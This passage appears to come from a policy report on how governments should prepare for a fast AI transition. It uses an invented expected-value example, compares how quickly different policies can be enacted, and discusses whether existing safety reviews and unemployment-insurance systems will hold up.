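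Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare now, because AI progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, but should use most of the measures only as evidence emerges. An example with invented numbers shows how preparing can be better than acting now or simply waiting. Suppose a strict rule would bring a net benefit of $200 billion if a fast transition is coming and a net cost of $50 billion if it isn't, and the chance of a fast transition is 20%. Adopting the rule today has an expected value of zero. Waiting a year to find out has an expected value of $40 billion if the government can still act in time. If $2 billion of preparation guarantees that it can, preparing is better than simply waiting whenever the chance of otherwise being too late is above 5%.

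This assumes that the answer will be clear after a year. After weeks inside Anthropic, METR was still very unsure how much the company's progress had sped up, so officials may have to decide without knowing.

The measured times support Chan and colleagues' argument more strongly for some policies than for others. A government can send cash within weeks using systems it already has, so it can wait for evidence before paying. It can't create a competent inspectorate that quickly, or manufacture and distribute vaccines as fast as AI might help someone design a virus. Better statistics, working benefit offices and staff who can test AI models would be useful in a slow transition too, which makes them easier to justify now than a power to halt research.

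Preparations also have to last until they are needed. The voluntary review in the June 2026 order closely resembles a mandatory one that Trump revoked on his first day back in office, 17 months earlier, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Unemployment insurance has been on the federal list of high-risk programmes since June 2022, and the Labor Department has published a plan to repair it, according to a later document from the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. In June 2026, Anthropic considered the system still unprepared for a large shock, and many states were still running it on outdated computers.
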